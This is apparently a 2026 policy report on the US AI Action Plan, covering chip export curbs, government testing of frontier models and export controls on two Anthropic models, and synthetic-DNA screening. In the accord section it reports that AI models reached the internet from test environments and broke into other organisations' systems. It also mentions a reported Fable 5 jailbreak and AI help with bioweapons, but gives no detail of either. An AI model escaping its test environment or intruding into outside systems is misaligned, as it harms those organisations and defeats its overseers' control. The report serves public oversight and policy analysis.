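Many in Congress did not trust the administration to maintain restrictions on chip sales. In 2025 Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican, and Elizabeth Warren, a Massachusetts Democrat, backed the GAIN AI Act, which would have made chipmakers serve American customers before selling advanced chips to China. Nvidia lobbied against it with White House support, and congressional leaders left it out of that year's defence bill.

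In July 2026 lawmakers moved to put three other measures into the next defence bill, and Beijing denounced them as a threat to global supply chains, as Chow (2026), in *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*, reported. Senate Democrats pressed Trump again in September, when he met Xi Jinping, according to Roll Call's *AI export controls debate rages as Trump, Xi meet* (2026). The fullest account of the three bills is by Faisal (2026), in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*, which draws on Bloomberg's reporting:

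- The AI Overwatch Act, which Banks leads in the Senate, would ban sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months. Congress would get 30 days to block licences for other advanced chips, such as the H200.
- The Chip Security Act would require location tracking or stock checks for advanced chips sent abroad.
- The MATCH Act would restrict the sale and servicing of chipmaking machines from ASML in the Netherlands and Tokyo Electron in Japan, and give allies 150 days to match American controls.

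The second and third bills closely follow the plan's proposals. The first would mostly write existing policy into law, since the administration already refuses to license Blackwell chips for China, but it would also prevent Trump from changing that policy. He said in August 2025 that he might allow sales of a weakened Blackwell.

Tim Scott gave his approval on 3 December 2026, just before the hearing with Huang. According to Faisal, his support had been the only thing still missing, and Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026) quoted Politico as calling it "a significant endorsement". Warren supports all three bills. As of early December, Congress had not published the final text of the defence bill or voted on it, and Trump would still have to sign it. A separate bill to put remote access under export controls, introduced by Representative Michael Lawler,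 a New York Republican, had passed the House but not the Senate.

At the hearing, Banks reminded Nvidia's chief executive, Huang, that the company had spent $5 million fighting the GAIN AI Act, "and now you're saying you're for it?" Huang's principle that America should get the best chips first is close to what the bill required. The committee had also authorised a subpoena for Lutnick in case he didn't appear voluntarily on 17 December. The White House still stood by Huang. According to Mollman and Feldman, Huang disclosed that Trump had called him twice during his brief absence and that Vice President JD Vance had offered to have officials reassure the board about his return.

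### Why safety advocates sided with the hawks

Most safety advocates who took a position opposed the sales. Americans for Responsible Innovation supported the GAIN AI Act and the Chip Security Act. Zvi Mowshowitz, who had liked most of the plan, argued that selling H200s was unwise. In January 2026, Dario Amodei of Anthropic compared the H200 sales to selling nuclear weapons to North Korea. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in keeping chips from its Chinese competitors.

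Few safety advocates share the hawks' goal of dominance, but they want the same policy for other reasons. A larger American lead gives American companies more time to test a dangerous model before a rival catches up. Chinese developers also release many of their best models as open weights, so slowing them delays the day when anyone can download a model that is very good at hacking. Some safety advocates also hope for an international agreement to slow down AI, and the location checks that hawks want for catching smugglers would help governments enforce it.

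*Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (2026), by Rehman, a blogger with no legal training, examines the version of the bill that a House committee passed in March 2026. The bill gives the commerce secretary up to a year to require security measures on exported chips, and Rehman complains that some of its deadlines are longer than the time left before very powerful AI may arrive. Stock checks would be optional, because the department could choose another method, such as timed messages. They would also be "periodic", which could give an owner time to move incriminating hardware. Rehman would prefer random or short-notice inspections, like those for nuclear sites.

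The alliance between hawks and safety advocates could break down over what to do with a lead. If controls keep American companies a year ahead, safety advocates would like them to spend some of that year on precautions, while hawks may want to use it to get two years ahead. The controls could also speed up China's effort to make its own chips. If that effort succeeds, hawks lose leverage over China, and safety advocates lose one of the few practical ways to verify an agreement with Beijing.

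## Government testing of frontier models

Chip controls limit what foreign buyers can get from American companies. The plan's other security measures deal with American companies' own models, and in July 2025 none of them required developers to do anything. Eleven months later, the Commerce Department used export law against two models from the American developer Anthropic, which switched them off for all customers worldwide.

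### What the plan asks for

On page 22, the White House warns that the most powerful models may soon help people carry out cyberattacks or make chemical, biological, nuclear and other weapons. It wants CAISI to test frontier models for these dangers, working with the developers and with agencies that have expertise in the weapons. It also wants CAISI to check adversaries' models for backdoors and foreign influence, which led CAISI to test DeepSeek and Kimi. It further recommends bringing leading AI researchers into government and keeping the tests up to date.

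Testers mostly want to know what a model could help an attacker do with its safeguards off, and how easily someone could bypass those safeguards. Developers also study both questions. The best practical reason for officials to take part is that developers lack classified knowledge about weapons, so they may not be able to tell a dangerous answer from a useless one.

The plan also calls for a research programme on interpretability, control and robustness, which the Defense Department's research agency, DARPA, would run with CAISI and the National Science Foundation. Control means keeping a model within set limits even when it doesn't behave as its developers intended. Robustness means that a model keeps working properly when somebody tries to trick it. The White House wants a hackathon as well, in which academics would look for flaws in AI systems.

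The plan builds on existing emergency arrangements to deal with accidents and attacks. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps defend civilian networks, would add AI to its instructions for handling incidents, and response teams would get suitable standards and equipment. A new centre under the Department of Homeland Security would pass on warnings about AI-related threats to companies that run power grids, hospitals and other critical infrastructure.

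The plan's only action on theft tells the Defense Department, Homeland Security, CAISI and the intelligence agencies to help developers protect their work from hackers and disloyal employees. It sets no minimum security standard. This provision may bear most directly on the race with China, because a thief who copies a model's weights gets the results of years of research without having to do it.

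### Testing as a way to stay ahead

The White House justifies these measures by the race with China, because they show officials what adversaries will soon have and help the armed forces get reliable AI. Neither reason requires delaying a model's release. Officials can learn from an American model what China will have next year and strengthen the country's defences while the company sells the model. Interpretability research can also continue for years alongside sales. The plan does not address what to do about an American model that would be dangerous in the hands of its own customers, and the government had to deal with one in April 2026.

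### Mythos

On 7 April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model exceptionally good at finding and exploiting security flaws in software. The company said the model was too dangerous to release to the public (Cameron, 2026, *Trump's new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration's stance*). Anthropic gave it only to a small group of companies, in a programme called Project Glasswing. According to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, these companies reportedly used it to find thousands of flaws in widely used software, which meant the flaws could be fixed before attackers learned of them.

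The ability to find holes in software helps both attackers and defenders, so it matters who gets a model with that ability first. A bank can close a hole in its software if it finds it before a criminal does, but otherwise it may learn about the hole from the theft. Giving defenders a head start is therefore useful even if everyone gets the same ability in the end.

The plan's prediction about adversaries held up well in this case. About five months after Mythos Preview, the Chinese open-weight model GLM-5.3 roughly matched it at building complete attacks. Defenders who knew what was coming had that time to prepare.

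The government had poor relations with Anthropic. The administration had labelled the company a national security threat after it refused to give the Pentagon unrestricted use of its technology, and Anthropic was challenging the label in court. Goldman (2026) reports in *Trump's AI policy team came into office opposing everything Biden did* that by early May, Trump was telling CNBC that the company was "shaping up".

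### CAISI's agreements with developers

In early May, CAISI announced agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI that let it test some of their models before release, study them afterwards and do other research. OpenAI and Anthropic had signed similar agreements in August 2024, when CAISI was still the US AI Safety Institute. CAISI said it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on models that were still unreleased.

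CAISI is small for this job. It had 20 to 30 full-time employees in June, according to the German Marshall Fund's *A Tap on the Brakes?* (2026). In January, Congress had approved up to $10 million to expand it. Goldman reports that the America First Policy Institute, a conservative think tank, still thought it was underfunded compared with similar institutes abroad. CAISI had also just replaced its director, Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, with Chris Fall, an Energy Department official in Trump's first term. Burns lost the job within days, and officials said nobody had told them about his appointment.

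Security specialists doubted how much these tests could achieve. Gary McGraw, who runs the Berryville Institute of Machine Learning, told Goldman that his organisation had identified 23 security risks inside the "black box" of frontier models, which only the developers can address. He feared that the developers would be policing themselves. Rob van der Veer supported testing but thought models would remain fragile however much anyone tested them, and advised companies to design their systems on the assumption that the model can fail. Both objections are reasonable, but the tests' only purpose under the plan was to warn the government about what models can do, and they can still be worth doing for that purpose.

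On 6 May, Kevin Hassett, director of the White House National Economic Council, told Fox Business that the administration was considering an order under which companies would release future models only after they had been "proven safe", "just like an FDA drug". The plan gave no agency the power to keep an AI model off the market, as the Food and Drug Administration can with a medicine. Hassett argued that his system would let American AI lead the world and be safe.

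### The order Trump would not sign

Trump was due to sign an order on 21 May at an Oval Office event with technology executives, but he cancelled it. According to an Associated Press story in Fortune (2026), he told reporters, "We're leading China, we're leading everybody", and said he did not want to get in the way of that lead. The Washington Times (2026) reported that he also said the order "could have been a blocker". The plan had treated the American lead as a reason to test American models, but Trump gave it as a reason to put off an order about testing them.

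Reports differ on how strict the May draft was. Axios' *Trump dodges AI rules for now with latest executive order* describes it as having "stricter requirements". But Davis Wright Tremaine found that the draft differed substantively from the order Trump signed twelve days later only in giving the government 90 days of early access to a model instead of 30. Axios' source said some officials had wanted to make access compulsory, though that doesn't mean the draft did so.

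David Sacks, who had left the White House but still advised it, secured the shorter period and the voluntary approach. He and Ryan Baasch, Hassett's deputy, also pushed for a clause ruling out compulsory licences. AI companies had objected to the 90 days as well, according to the German Marshall Fund.

How much a 90-day wait would harm the United States depends on whether it is trying to lead in capability or in market share. A developer can train its next model while officials test the last one, so a wait before release need not reduce the American lead in capability. Anthropic had already voluntarily kept Mythos Preview off general sale for six weeks when Trump cancelled the event. The wait would do more harm to market share, because customers may spend those three months getting used to a competitor's product. In his remark, Trump did not distinguish between the two goals or estimate the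 harm to either.

### How the June order works

Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June. Its text, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave agencies 60 days to set up the following process:

1. Officials develop secret tests of how good AI models are at hacking, and set a threshold.
2. A developer can ask whether a model it is working on meets the threshold. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which conducts electronic espionage and protects government secrets, decides. A model that meets it is a "covered frontier model".
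3. The developer can then give the government access to the model for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners".
4. The government and the developer work together to choose those partners, who get the model early so that they can protect critical infrastructure.

Under the order, the government would get a model up to 30 days before its release to trusted partners, which can come much earlier than public release. Many news outlets reported it as up to 30 days before public release. Anthropic's partners had Mythos Preview for about two months before the company offered a limited version of that model's successor to the public. If a developer follows the same pattern under the order, officials will see a model about three months before ordinary customers do. The order doesn't set how long partners should have a model before the public gets it.

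The order is also narrower than the plan. The secret tests cover hacking but not chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, and the order never mentions CAISI. The Treasury, the NSA and CISA are in charge, and they must consult several other bodies, including the Commerce Department, which houses CAISI. Davis Wright Tremaine still expected CAISI to play a meaningful part, since much of the government's expertise is there. CISA has a bigger role, but its staff had shrunk from 3,400 to 2,200 under Trump, according to the German Marshall Fund.

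There are good reasons to keep the tests secret. A published test could give attackers ideas, and developers could train their models to do well or badly on it. But Davis Wright Tremaine points out that secrecy also lets officials widen or narrow the definition of a covered model without telling the public. A company can't work out for itself whether its next model will be covered.

The order also directs agencies to strengthen their own network defences, help rural hospitals and community banks get AI security tools, and make prosecuting people who hack with AI a priority. It sets up a clearinghouse through which companies and agencies can share the work of finding and fixing software flaws. The White House launched the clearinghouse in mid-July, about two weeks late.

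Sacks and Baasch got the clause they wanted, under which nothing in this part of the order authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models.

### Eighteen days without Fable

In the second week of June, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public. Fable 5 is the same underlying model as Claude Mythos 5 but with more safeguards. Only selected customers could use Mythos 5. On 12 June, the government ordered the company to stop all foreign nationals from using either model.

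Export controls can apply inside the United States. When an American company gives a foreign employee or customer access to controlled technology, the law can treat this as an export to that person's country, even if both are in Chicago. The order even covered Anthropic's foreign employees. According to *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic suspended both models for everybody because it could not reliably check users' nationality in real time.

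The law firm Greenberg Traurig called this the first known use of American export controls against a particular frontier model on national security grounds (*AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*). In *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"*, Brian Egan, a former legal adviser to the State Department and the National Security Council, described the controls as "unprecedented" (Egan, 2026).

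The government was concerned about a possible jailbreak of Fable 5, because a user who got round all of its safeguards would in effect have Mythos 5. According to the email security company Paubox, Amazon had reported a technique, but Anthropic said it did not expose any abilities unique to a Mythos-level model. A senior official blamed Anthropic's "recklessness" in dealing with the weakness and said it had damaged the government's trust (Lawrence, 2026, *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*). Anthropic said the government had not told it what the national security concerns were. Without the technical evidence, outsiders can't tell whether the export controls prevented any harm.

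Anthropic said officials should be able to block unsafe releases, but under a law whose process was "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts", according to ABC News' *Anthropic says it has taken its latest AI models offline* (2026).

Late in June, officials let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to a group of government-approved organisations. They lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, 18 days after imposing them, according to Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026). Fortune (2026) reported that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that the government had worked with Anthropic to ensure Fable's "alignment" with American interests. AI researchers normally use that word for whether a model does what its developers intend.

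Anthropic also made four commitments to the government, including giving it access to models for evaluation before release, according to GovCon Wire. Early access was voluntary under the order of 2 June. Nobody has shown that officials made early access a condition for lifting the controls, but Anthropic was negotiating while its two best models were off the market.

The episode also conflicts with the plan's aim of getting the world to build on American AI. The controls cut off customers in allied countries such as Britain and Japan. They ended on the day proposals to the American AI Exports Program were due. Paubox quotes a post by Christopher Padilla, who ran export controls under George W. Bush, that contrasted the restrictions on Anthropic's models with the same bureau's "permissive policy" on selling advanced chips to China in exchange for "a cut of the take".

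### Who gets the next model

OpenAI was also affected. The administration asked it to limit the release of GPT-5.6, and by July was telling developers which companies and agencies could use the latest frontier models, according to *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026), a CNBC story carried by ChinaTechNews. Until then, Anthropic and OpenAI had chosen their own early customers.

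A White House official told CNBC that the government does not approve private companies' releases. Both accounts may be accurate, since officials can influence who gets a model first without deciding whether the company may sell it. But early access to a model that finds thousands of security flaws is valuable, and a bank that the government leaves off the list is at a disadvantage to one it includes. In June, the White House had said in its fact sheet on the order, *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, that it was "not in the business of picking winners and losers".

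### The September accord

On 29 September, Trump signed an executive order that made "super intelligence" the government's preferred term for AI, as Compton (2026) reported in *Trump signs executive order rebranding AI as 'Super Intelligence'*. The safety measures were in a separate two-page agreement, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Trump signed with leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia.

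*Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes four layers of checks for companies that train and deploy frontier models. The company monitors each model's abilities and alignment, including hacking, biological and chemical dangers, and ensures models don't break into other systems. A separate internal team checks that this monitoring works. An independent outside auditor or evaluator checks it again. Finally, independent members of the board receive everyone's reports and make sure the company fixes any problems.

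The accord covers more dangers than the June order, and its clause about break-ins responds to real incidents. Anthropic had reported four cases in which its models reached the internet from a test environment and got into other organisations' systems, and OpenAI and Meta had disclosed similar incidents. But none of the accord's four layers involves a government tester, so a company could comply fully without giving CAISI or the NSA access to its model.

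Trump called the accord "morally binding" and said that AI companies should police themselves. The signatories wrote that it might eventually make sense to turn the measures into law. *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reports that Vice President JD Vance welcomed the administration's preference for working with AI companies over regulating them. Three months earlier, the administration had blocked foreign users from a signatory's best models with immediate effect.

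### Is this licensing?

Under a licensing system, a company normally needs permission before it sells something, an official can refuse, and selling without permission is illegal. The June order rules out all three. Yet in October, Conner (2026) called the result a "de facto AI model licensing system" in the Lawfare article *The Many Open Questions*.

Lawyers had anticipated this. In June, Ropes & Gray (2026) described the order as "voluntary in form" but noted that it created extensive machinery for reviewing models before release. Davis Wright Tremaine wondered whether officials would use early access to impose "soft mandates" or win concessions from developers. The table compares what the law requires with what a company risks if it refuses.

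| Measure | Legally binding? | Risk for a developer that refuses |
|---|---|---|
| CAISI's testing agreements | No | CAISI can't penalise it |
| Early access under the June order | No | No penalty under the order |
| Requests to limit a release, as with GPT-5.6 | No | Officials might turn to export controls |
| Export controls, as with Fable 5 | Yes | Fines or criminal prosecution |
| The September accord | No | Bad publicity |

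Only the export controls are compulsory, but they give developers with customers around the world good reason to accept requests they could legally refuse, because the government can halt much of their business in an afternoon. In that sense Conner's description is fair for the few companies that make the most capable models, though it would be an exaggeration for the rest of the industry. The Fable episode is the only known case in which the government made a developer withdraw a model.

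In some ways, a real licence would be better for the companies, because an applicant usually knows the criteria and can appeal against a refusal. The government was due to have the details of its voluntary framework ready by 1 August, but it had not published them by mid-October. Conner writes that the public does not know which models the framework covers, who has access to it, or whether it stops developers from sharing models with other governments. The last question matters to Britain, whose AI Security Institute also tests frontier models.

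In September, Sacks said that product liability, rather than a system of approvals, should discipline developers, according to *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* (Constantin, 2026). People harmed by a defective product can sue its maker, so companies save money by being careful. This approach avoids delays before release, but it works less well for hacking, because the victim may never learn which model the attacker used, and a court can only award damages after the attack.

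### Extension of the plan, or departure?

There is a good case that the government was following the plan in 2026. The plan warned about models that could help with cyberattacks, and Mythos was such a model. It asked CAISI to test frontier models with their developers, and CAISI signed up three more developers. The clearinghouse resembles the plan's centre for sharing warnings. The White House presented the June order as part of the same effort as the plan, but its fact sheet mentions only the plan's call to remove "onerous regulations" and not its chapter on testing, which would have supported the connection much better.

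The argument that policy departed from the plan relies mostly on events after 2 June. Under the plan, tests gave the government information, and developers decided what to release and to whom. By July, officials were helping to decide who could use a model. The plan aimed its export controls at adversaries, but the Commerce Department used them to block access to an American product worldwide. Whitford and Dress (2026), in *One year in, US security response tests AI Action Plan*, judged that the plan's emphasis on security looked prescient, but that the White House had veered from it and created market uncertainty.

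Commentators writing in the first days of June disagreed about how much the order alone changed policy. Cameron saw "a fundamental shift" from a hands-off approach. The German Marshall Fund called it "small but meaningful" and far from a U-turn, noting that the European Union's AI Act requires evaluations of advanced models. The second view fits the text better, since the order took an idea already in the plan and added a timetable and a secret threshold. The export control, by contrast, departed from the plan by stopping a release. The plan had given officials no reason or procedure for doing that, so the government had to improvise both.

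Domestic politics probably contributed too. The German Marshall Fund attributes the change in June to Mythos and the coming midterm elections, with nearly twice as many voters viewing AI negatively as positively. Steve Bannon, Trump's former strategist, led a group of Trump supporters who wanted the government to vet models and stop "unelected elites" from experimenting on the public. Their complaint was about who had power over Americans and did not depend on China.

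### How the three groups responded

Accelerationists were the angriest. Executives who had supported Trump's deregulation called his improvised crackdown worse than anything Biden had proposed, according to a Politico report covered in Constantin (2026), *Silicon Valley paid to kill AI regulation*. Some wanted Biden-style regulation back, according to PYMNTS (2026), *Tech Companies Scramble to Respond to Shifting White House AI Policies*. Biden's 2023 order had required companies training the largest models to share certain safety results with the government. Companies could plan for that requirement, and it was a lighter burden than losing a product for 18 days.

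The race gave hawks reasons for both positions. They want to keep China from getting a model that can break into computer networks, and they want the government to know what such a model can do before anyone else does. But they also want American companies to outsell Chinese ones, and sudden controls make American suppliers look unreliable. The America First Policy Institute's complaint about CAISI's budget suggests that some people on the nationalist right wanted more testing. Padilla called the lifting of the controls on Fable "good news", but said the affair showed the dangers of "ad hoc, transactional policymaking".

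Advocates of more oversight got part of what they wanted, in a form many of them distrusted. Rumman Chowdhury, a former US science envoy for AI, told Goldman that the administration had completely reversed its position. She worried that evaluations would become "another political tool that the administration wants to own and wield". Anthropic's treatment lends some support to her worry, because the administration was already fighting the company in court when it became the first to face controls. But Anthropic's models were also the best known for their hacking ability, which could explain the choice without a political motive.

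By the autumn, Anthropic, which had long asked for regulation, and some executives who had fought it both wanted clear rules. They would probably disagree about how strict the rules should be. Anthropic wanted the government to have the legal power to block dangerous releases, and Sacks had spent the spring making sure that the June order contained no such power.

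## Screening orders for synthetic DNA

In 2026 the government tried to control who could use the most capable AI models. The last chapter of the plan, "Invest in Biosecurity", proposes a later check, when someone orders genetic material. Someone who learns from an AI model how to make a dangerous virus still needs this material, and laboratories usually order it from specialist companies. The White House wants those companies to check what each customer is ordering and who the customer is.

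### How screening works

DNA and the related molecule RNA are nucleic acids, chains of small units whose sequence carries genetic information. A researcher can send a sequence to a supplier, which makes the molecule and ships it. Some laboratories make their own with a benchtop synthesiser.

Synthesis screening consists of two checks. In the first, software compares the order with a database of "sequences of concern", which are stretches of genetic code linked to dangerous pathogens or toxins. If it finds a match, a specialist usually reviews the order, because many harmless sequences resemble harmful ones. In the second, the supplier confirms the customer's identity and, for a sequence of concern, asks whether the customer has a legitimate use for it, as a vaccine laboratory might. If the answers are unsatisfactory, the supplier can refuse the order and report it.

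Companies began screening voluntarily about two decades ago. *The evolution of the United States nucleic acid screening policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026) recounts two of the events that alarmed the companies. In 2002, scientists in New York State announced that they had made working poliovirus from synthetic DNA, and in 2006 a *Guardian* reporter had a tiny fragment of the smallpox genome delivered to a London house. Five large suppliers formed a consortium in 2009 and adopted a common screening procedure. But screening takes specialists' time, which is expensive and has become a larger share of the cost as DNA has got cheaper, so a company that screens carefully can lose business to one that doesn't.

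AI has made screening more urgent because chatbots might explain laboratory work to people who could not otherwise do it, and design tools might produce harmful molecules that no database lists. *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Mehta and Hopkins, 2026) states that AI now affects nearly every step in developing a biological weapon. It describes synthesis, where a digital sequence becomes a physical substance, as the main point at which someone can still intervene.

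### How much AI adds to the danger

The best evidence on chatbots comes from a randomised trial by Hong and colleagues, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026). They recruited 153 people, mostly undergraduates with little experience of biology, to attempt tasks in a real laboratory that resembled parts of the work of building a virus. Over 39 sessions, 77 participants used AI models from mid-2025 as well as the internet, and 76 used the internet alone.

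Four people in the AI group and five in the internet group completed the core set of tasks, which is not a significant difference. The AI group did somewhat better on four of the five individual tasks. Combining the results, the researchers estimated that AI made people about 1.4 times as likely to succeed at a typical task, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62. Four members of the internet group admitted to using AI occasionally, but leaving them out did not change the conclusions.

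The trial is good evidence that a chatbot in 2025 could not quickly turn most beginners into competent virologists. It also supports sceptics who have long argued that laboratory work depends on practical know-how that people can't learn from text. But it can't rule out a smaller effect that would still matter. If AI had doubled the completion rate, about ten people in the AI group would have finished, and a trial of this size would probably have missed the difference. The models were more than a year old by the end of 2026, and the trial did not test how much AI helps trained biologists.

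Five people finished the tasks without AI, so the case for screening doesn't depend entirely on what AI adds.

Epstein and colleagues describe an October 2025 study in which scientists from Microsoft, DNA suppliers and other organisations showed that AI could redesign harmful proteins so that some screening software no longer recognised them. The team then helped write a software update, after which the screening caught all but 3 per cent of the harmful orders. Developers can therefore fix most of this kind of weakness if they find it first.

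Screening also has problems unrelated to AI. Epstein and colleagues report that in a 2024 test, 36 of 38 companies were willing to fill disguised orders related to the 1918 influenza virus. The industry consortium called the test misleading because the companies knew that the orders came from well-known laboratories at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). If the companies agreed because they trusted MIT, the test is weak evidence of what they would sell to a stranger.

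### Three actions and no rival

The plan's biosecurity chapter recommends three actions:

1. Every institution that receives federal money for scientific research must use suppliers and synthesisers with robust screening and customer checks. The government should enforce this "rather than relying on voluntary attestation", in which suppliers simply declare that they comply.
2. The White House science office should bring government and industry together to find a way for suppliers to share data on potentially fraudulent or malicious customers. Otherwise, a customer whom one company turns away can try the next.
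3. CAISI should work with security agencies and researchers to build and maintain tests of AI models for national-security risks. This duplicated bullet doesn't mention biology, but its place in this chapter suggests that the White House had biological risks in mind.

The chapter doesn't mention a race, China or even unnamed adversaries, unlike the chapters on frontier-model testing and chip controls. It warns that "malicious actors" could use AI to make pathogens. The plan threatens allies with tariffs over export controls, but on screening it says only that the United States should "work with allies and partners" so that other countries adopt it too.

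A race argument would fit this subject badly. Epidemics can cross borders, so Americans are also safer when a Chinese supplier refuses to sell to a terrorist. Mehta and Hopkins note that China has no national screening policy, but its largest suppliers, including BGI, belong to the industry consortium and say they screen orders. They also warn that mistrust between Washington and Beijing can stop companies from sharing warnings about suspicious customers.

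Some American supporters of screening appealed to competition. *Recommendations to OSTP for Gene Synthesis Screening Framework* (2025), which Americans for Responsible Innovation sent to the White House science office that July, presents screening as compatible with keeping America's "biotechnology edge". Franz (2026) makes a similar connection in the title of an opinion article for the American Enterprise Institute, *Why Universal Gene Synthesis Screening Protects American Biotech*.

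### From the 2024 framework to the 2026 policy

The plan's first action builds on the Biden White House's *Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* (2024), which described screening as a way to reduce the misuse of "AI-enabled biotechnologies". Researchers with federal life-science funding would have to buy from suppliers that followed the framework, but suppliers could vouch for their own compliance. *A risk-based framework to guide oversight of nucleic acid constructs* gives the starting dates as 26 April 2025 for the basic requirements and 13 October 2026 for stricter ones. Biden had also told two agencies to develop technical standards and stress tests for screening. Neither had done so when Trump revoked Biden's AI order in January 2025.

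On 5 May 2025 Trump signed Executive Order 14292, which mainly concerns research that could make pathogens more dangerous. It gave officials 90 days to "revise or replace" the framework. It also called for a strategy, due in November, to extend screening beyond federally funded research. The White House published the AI Action Plan eleven days before the first deadline, so the plan's proposals on screening mostly repeated work that Trump had already ordered. The plan was narrower than his order because it covered only institutions that receive federal funding.

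Officials missed both deadlines. In June 2026, Epstein and colleagues wrote that the order had rescinded the 2024 framework and that researchers were unsure which rules applied. That August, the Wilson Center treated the framework as still in force. The wording of Trump's order fits the Wilson Center's reading better, but the framework is unlikely to work well if researchers don't know whether it still applies. The Wilson Center also found no government-wide replacement that included enforcement, and no arrangement for suppliers to share data on customers.

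The White House issued a replacement on 5 November 2026, 15 months late. The exports programme also ran months behind schedule, so the delay doesn't necessarily mean that officials neglected biosecurity because it was unrelated to the race. The table compares the new policy with the old framework, using details from NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* and CITI Program's *National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*. NTI, the Nuclear Threat Initiative, is a non-profit that works on nuclear and biological threats, and CITI trains researchers in the rules they have to follow.

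| | 2024 framework | 2026 policy |
|---|---|---|
| Who must comply | Recipients of federal life-science funding | The same |
| How a supplier qualifies | Declares that it complies | Uses government-verified screening and joins a public list |
| Records of orders | Kept for at least 3 years | Kept for at least 8 years |
| Benchtop synthesisers | Seller checks the buyer | The machine must also refuse jobs that a verified screener has not authorised |
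| Full effect | Planned for October 2026 | October 2027 |

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which houses CAISI, will write the standards and run mock attacks to test whether screening works. An institution that breaks the rules can lose its federal funding immediately and be ineligible for up to five years. One researcher's violation can count against the whole institution. These penalties provide the enforcement that the plan's first action called for, though the full requirements will apply a year later than Biden's would have.

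The policy partly carries out the second action. Screening services must report flagged orders to federal authorities such as the FBI, which might notice one person approaching several companies. The plan, however, called for suppliers to share data with each other, so that a second company could refuse the person's order before sending anything. As for the third action, the secret tests that Trump ordered in June 2026 cover hacking but not biology.

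### What specialists liked and what they found missing

Safety advocates welcomed this part of the plan in July 2025, and biosecurity specialists had wanted stronger screening for years. Screening is attractive partly because it works whichever AI model an attacker has used. A supplier can refuse to make the DNA even if the model was open-weight and so cannot be recalled.

*美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026), a Chinese article based on reporting by the journal *Science*, describes specialists' reactions to the November policy. Drew Endy of Stanford University thought the move from voluntary to verified screening was real progress. Kevin Esvelt of MIT, one of the scientists behind the 2024 test of suppliers, expected the policy to make misuse harder.

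Their main complaint was that private laboratories, companies and individuals don't have to follow the policy unless they take federal research money. Private funders pay for an estimated 25 per cent of the research on human pathogens in the United States. Esvelt hoped that suppliers would screen everybody once they had to screen federally funded customers, but NTI points out that nothing requires them to. Suppliers with only private customers have little reason to pay for screening.

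Esvelt also thought the policy exempts some short sequences it should cover. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University worried about benchtop machines already in use, because the policy encourages manufacturers to take them back but doesn't require it. She noted that there are other ways to obtain or alter dangerous pathogens, and wanted more spending on vaccines and hospital preparedness, which would also help in a natural pandemic. The plan's biosecurity chapter includes neither measure. Endy doubted that NIST would have enough money for all its new work, and its duties under the policy depend on available funding.

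Most of the world's suppliers are also outside American jurisdiction. *Compounding asymmetries in nucleic acid synthesis screening* (Zakaria, Peresson et al., 2026) reports that only a small fraction of more than 700 known suppliers worldwide publicly show that they screen. The United States has some influence over foreign suppliers because its laboratories and companies buy 30 to 40 per cent of the world's synthetic DNA, according to Mehta and Hopkins. A supplier that wants federally funded American customers will have to meet American standards.

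Monrad, Janika and Tessa (2026), in *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*, suggest that success by 2030 would mean more than 80 per cent of suppliers checking both orders and customers, and 90 per cent correctly identifying dangerous sequences in realistic tests. They also want DNA to stay cheap and easy for legitimate researchers to buy.

### Bills to cover everyone

Only Congress can readily extend the requirement to all suppliers. In January 2026 Tom Cotton, an Arkansas Republican, and Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat, introduced the Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act in the Senate. It would make every company that sells synthetic DNA or benchtop synthesisers in the United States screen orders and verify customers who want sequences of concern. The Commerce Department would decide which sequences are of concern. The House has its own bipartisan bill, H.R. 10197.

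Mandatory screening has unusually broad support. GEN's *Open Letter* (2026) describes a June appeal for it from biologists, technologists, national security experts and former White House officials. Major American suppliers also want a law, partly because it would impose the same costs on competitors that now skip the checks. Mehta and Hopkins caution that large companies can afford compliance more easily than small ones, so badly designed rules could protect dominant companies.

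Some opponents of state screening laws have used the same argument as opponents of state AI laws. When Maryland considered a screening bill in 2021, the state's technology council objected to a "patchwork" of state rules and said screening needed federal regulation. The sponsors withdrew the bill, and five years later Congress still had not passed a federal one. Legislators in New York and California have since introduced their own screening bills.

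Both bills will lapse in January 2027 unless Congress passes them first. NTI wants the sponsors to combine them and pass the result early in the next Congress. The European Union may act sooner. Mehta and Hopkins expect it to adopt its proposed Biotech Act in 2027. The act would require every company selling synthetic DNA in the EU to screen orders, with fines of up to 5 per cent of global annual revenue.

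## China's own AI strategy and the 2026 talks

Checking who orders dangerous DNA makes sense whether or not the United States has a rival, but most of the plan's other policies depend on the assumption that China is racing toward the same goal. The White House never defends that assumption in the plan. China's government wants to lead the world in AI, but its policies are mostly about getting AI into factories, offices and public services. The people in China who talk most about building superintelligence run private companies.

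### What Beijing says it wants

In July 2017, eight years before the American plan, China's State Council (its cabinet) set the goal of making the country the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030. It also aimed for a core AI industry worth 1 trillion yuan (about $150 billion at the time) by that year.

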